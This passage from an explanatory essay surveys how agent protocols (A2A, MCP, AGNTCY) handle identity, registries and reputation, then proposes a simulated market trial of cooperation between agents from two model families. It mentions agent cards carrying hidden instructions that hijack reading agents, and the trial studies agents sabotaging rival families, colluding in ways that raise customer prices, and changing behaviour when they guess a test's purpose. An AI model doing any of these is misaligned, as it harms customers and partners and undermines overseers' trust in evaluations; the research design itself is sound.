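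The card therefore needn't reveal that a wholesaler's agent runs on an Alder model if the wholesaler is the provider. If Alder offers the agent itself, the provider's name reveals the developer. Agents can also search a registry (a directory of cards) by provider, according to *Agent Discovery in A2A*, so a buyer could exclude a developer without receiving an offer from it.

A2A has two features that would help the paper market's operator. An agent can mark a task as rejected, so the operator could count how often each family rejects the other's tasks. An agent can also pause a task until it gets permission, and if it's working for another agent, that agent can pass the request up the chain. A conflict could reach the principals this way, but the protocol has no rule for who decides between them.

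A2A lacks most of the other levers. Ghumare notes that it has no standard registry and leaves payment to a separate protocol, so it doesn't govern which agents meet or what is at stake. An agent can check that a signed card hasn't been altered, but it must decide for itself whether to trust the organisation that signed it. Cards can also contain hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that reads them.

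The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, such as a warehouse's stock list. The project calls its July 2026 version the largest revision since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to MCP's *Key Changes*, this version no longer has sessions, and every request carries the identity and capabilities of the software that sent it. A tool can therefore identify the software calling it, which might reveal an agent's developer, but the protocol keeps no record of the agent's past behavior.

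Newer schemes deal with identity. AGNTCY (2026), a project that builds shared infrastructure for agents, describes a catalogue that can list both A2A agents and MCP tools under names tied to an internet domain, which could make agents easier to trace. But a domain's owner could presumably create any number of names, so a market might have to attach the record to the whole domain. That seems fair if each wholesaler has its own domain, because the record would belong to the firm responsible. If Alder ran all its agents under one domain, though, they would all share a reputation.

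None of these protocols requires agents to deal with outsiders, keeps a shared record of their conduct or affects whose behaviour they copy. The operator would have to add all three. The protocols still matter, because Tomašev and colleagues warn that without open standards, agents may end up in "walled gardens" where they can't reach agents on other platforms. For Alder and Birch, that would mean a mixing rate of zero.

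### A trial to separate the four views

A single experiment could test where the four views disagree. It would put ten Alder agents and ten Birch agents in each of many simulated markets, all as wholesalers selling to simple programs that stand in for customers. The researchers would vary the rules in three ways:

- Mixing: 10%, 50% or 90% of an agent's dealings with other wholesalers are with the other family.
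- Rewards: either all the wholesalers share the market's total profit, or the family that earns more takes a bonus.
- Records: agents see each wholesaler's own record, a single score for each family, or no record at all.

That makes 18 combinations, so with ten markets for each, the trial needs 180 markets. The researchers should count each market as a single observation, as Chen did with each society.

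In each round, an agent could lend a partner a lorry, which would cost the lender 7 and benefit the partner by 10. It could also pay 1 to destroy 10 worth of the partner's stock. After 200 rounds, every agent would meet newcomers with no record and decide whether to help them at the same cost, with no chance of being repaid. The newcomers would include agents from Alder, Birch and a third family, as well as some with no label. The researchers would measure harm to third parties by how much more customers paid than in markets where wholesalers couldn't communicate.

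The four views predict different results:

| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Structured contact | Shared rewards increase help to newcomers from the other family, even without records |
| Frequent dealings | With individual records, help across families rises as mixing rises |
| Individual records | Individual records increase help at every mixing rate, and matter more than mixing does |
| Settling goals and limiting contact | The family bonus causes sabotage whatever the records, and more mixing brings more of it |

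Masuda's model predicts more specifically that more mixing will reduce help when agents see only a family score. Supporters of limited contact would also expect customers to pay most when rewards are shared and mixing is high.

The researchers should report both total sabotage and sabotage per interaction between the two families. An agent has nine times as many chances to harm the other family at 90% mixing as at 10%, so total sabotage could rise even if agents became less hostile.

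They would also need a comparison in which all twenty agents run on the same model and the family names are arbitrary. If those markets split just as badly, the names would be causing the split, not any real difference between developers. The instructions shouldn't mention bias or loyalty, since agents that guess what a test measures may change their behaviour.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend piloting in a closed setting before agents trade with real money, and this trial could begin that way. Whoever runs it should use several pairs of developers and repeat the trial when any of those developers releases a new model.
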